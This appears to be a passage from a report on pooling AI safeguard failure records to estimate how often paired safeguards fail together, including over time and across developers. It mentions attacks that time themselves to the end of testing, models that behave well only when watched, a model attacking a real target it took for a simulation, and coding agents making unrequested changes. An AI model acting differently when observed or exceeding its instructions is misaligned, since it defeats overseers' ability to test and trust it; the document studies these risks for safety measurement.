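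In simulated banking tasks, all 48 of Singh's test histories led to a pass. The systems then failed on 96 of 192 further tasks under attack and none of 191 without one. In another experiment, an AI controller inferred from unreliable hints whether the assessment was over, so an attacker may not need to know exactly when testing stops. Continued monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, but it also stopped many runs early and roughly halved the number of tasks completed.

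Singh's attacker was an outside program, but the same reasoning applies to a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real target that it took for a simulated one. An AI pool should therefore keep failure rates from tests separate from those from real use, even when the safeguards are the same.

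Deliberate attacks also need a different counting rule. If an attacker finds a prompt that defeats both safeguards and uses it 500 times before the developer fixes the flaw, counting each use as an independent joint failure would make the alpha factor look very high and very precise. Recording one flaw, the effort it took to find, and how long it stayed open would be more informative. Analysts could then use the pooled records to estimate how many hours of skilled attack a pair of safeguards withstands.

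That estimate would still depend on who was attacking. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which calculates statistical limits on the risk from AI agents, warns that such limits hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. A developer could avoid overstating its evidence by reporting the result as "no joint failure in 2,000 hours of attack by this team".

### Models that change within months

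Ma and colleagues use fifteen years of data for each update of the American estimates. A long window gives analysts more events, but because developers may replace an AI model several times a year, many of those events will come from models that nobody uses any more.

To compare the options, suppose the invented pool has now run for two years with 100 failure events a quarter. It recorded 20 joint failures in the first year and 12 in the second, including 2 in the latest quarter.

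| Method | α_2 | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest quarter only | 0.020 | 0.002–0.070 |
| Latest year only | 0.030 | 0.016–0.052 |
| All data, with weights that halve every six months | 0.032 | About 0.015–0.057 |
| All data, weighted equally | 0.040 | 0.028–0.056 |

(The discounted estimate assumes that the first year's joint failures were spread fairly evenly over its quarters.)

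Data from the latest quarter are the most relevant but are consistent with almost any conclusion. Weighting all quarters equally gives the narrowest range, but that range may be centred on an outdated value. Discounting older events avoids a sudden jump when one drops out of the window, but the analyst must choose the half-life, and the data provide little basis for choosing it. With this few events, a half-life of six months or a year seems reasonable, and analysts should publish the results for both.

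Recent quarters are also the least complete. Anthropic, for example, did not find its January 2026 incident until August. Joint failures probably take longer to discover than single ones because they raise fewer alarms, so the latest figures will tend to understate them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes a model of reporting delays for this reason.

An incident's age is a poor guide to whether it is still relevant. A model update can make last month's failure impossible, while a careless network setting can recur with every model. Analysts can instead code incidents by mechanism, such as "monitor trusted a falsified record", and keep an old incident for as long as its mechanism could still operate.

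There is some evidence that failure mechanisms persist from one model to another. *Wink* (2026) looked for the same kinds of misbehaviour in two Claude models that wrote code, and found the same categories in both but at different rates. Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7 per cent of sessions and Opus 4.5 in 13.2 per cent. They made unrequested changes in 6.6 and 5.2 per cent of sessions, respectively.

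The mix of failures can change as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, found that faults in the code became a smaller share of the problems over time, while failures in the interaction with users, such as ignoring their constraints, became a larger share. Analysts could therefore use old incidents in the pool to decide which failure mechanisms to include, and recent ones to estimate how common each is.

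Developers can also rerun old events, which nuclear operators can't do with a pump failure from 2011. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. If the new safeguards stopped 15 of the invented pool's 20 first-year joint failures in such a test, that would be a better reason to discount those failures than their age.

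However, the developer may have designed the new safeguards around the incidents it replays. The safeguards would then work better on those incidents than on new ones. As with corrected pump failures, analysts would also have to discount single failures by the same standard as shared ones.

These methods work only if the log identifies the model correctly. In Yang's experiment, an alias for one AI reviewer returned the wrong version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the error was a field that recorded the model for each call. Every record in a pool should contain that field.

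### Failures that strike several developers

The pool's alpha factor of 0.03 covers only within-system joint failures. Estimating how often one cause strikes several developers is a separate task.

The two problems interact. Suppose one contractor's mistake caused four of the 12 joint failures, each at a different company. The pool then contains only nine distinct causes, so its estimate is less certain. In the cross-developer estimate, the four records count as one event that affected four of the five developers.

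To estimate cross-developer failures, the pool would need:

- one identifier for each cause, which all members use
- the time at which the weakness began at each developer, as well as the time of discovery
- a statement from every member after each event about whether it had the same weakness, even if nothing went wrong
- a list of shared contractors, software and models, so that analysts know who was exposed to what
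- complete records from all members for the same period

The statements from unaffected members are the least familiar item, but *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) already proposes something similar. It recommends that developers explain why they don't expect serious misalignment seen in another company's model to appear in their own. Anthropic's review of its past tests after OpenAI's disclosure shows that such a check can find real incidents.

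With these records, an analyst could calculate a separate set of alpha factors that treats the developers as the components. Suppose the five developers identify 30 distinct causes of failure in a year, of which 24 affected one developer, 4 affected two, 1 affected three and 1 affected all five. The estimated share of causes that affect all five is 1/30, with a 95 per cent range of about 0.001 to 0.17. One such event in a year is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 years to five or six a year.

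Recruiting more developers would do little to narrow that last range. A sixth developer would add more pairs of safeguards, and so more evidence about how often safeguards within a system fail together. But a cause that affects the whole industry produces only one event, however many companies report it. Analysts would have to observe the industry for longer, while its models, suppliers and attackers keep changing. Meanwhile, they could identify the contractors and software that several developers share and estimate directly how often each one fails.
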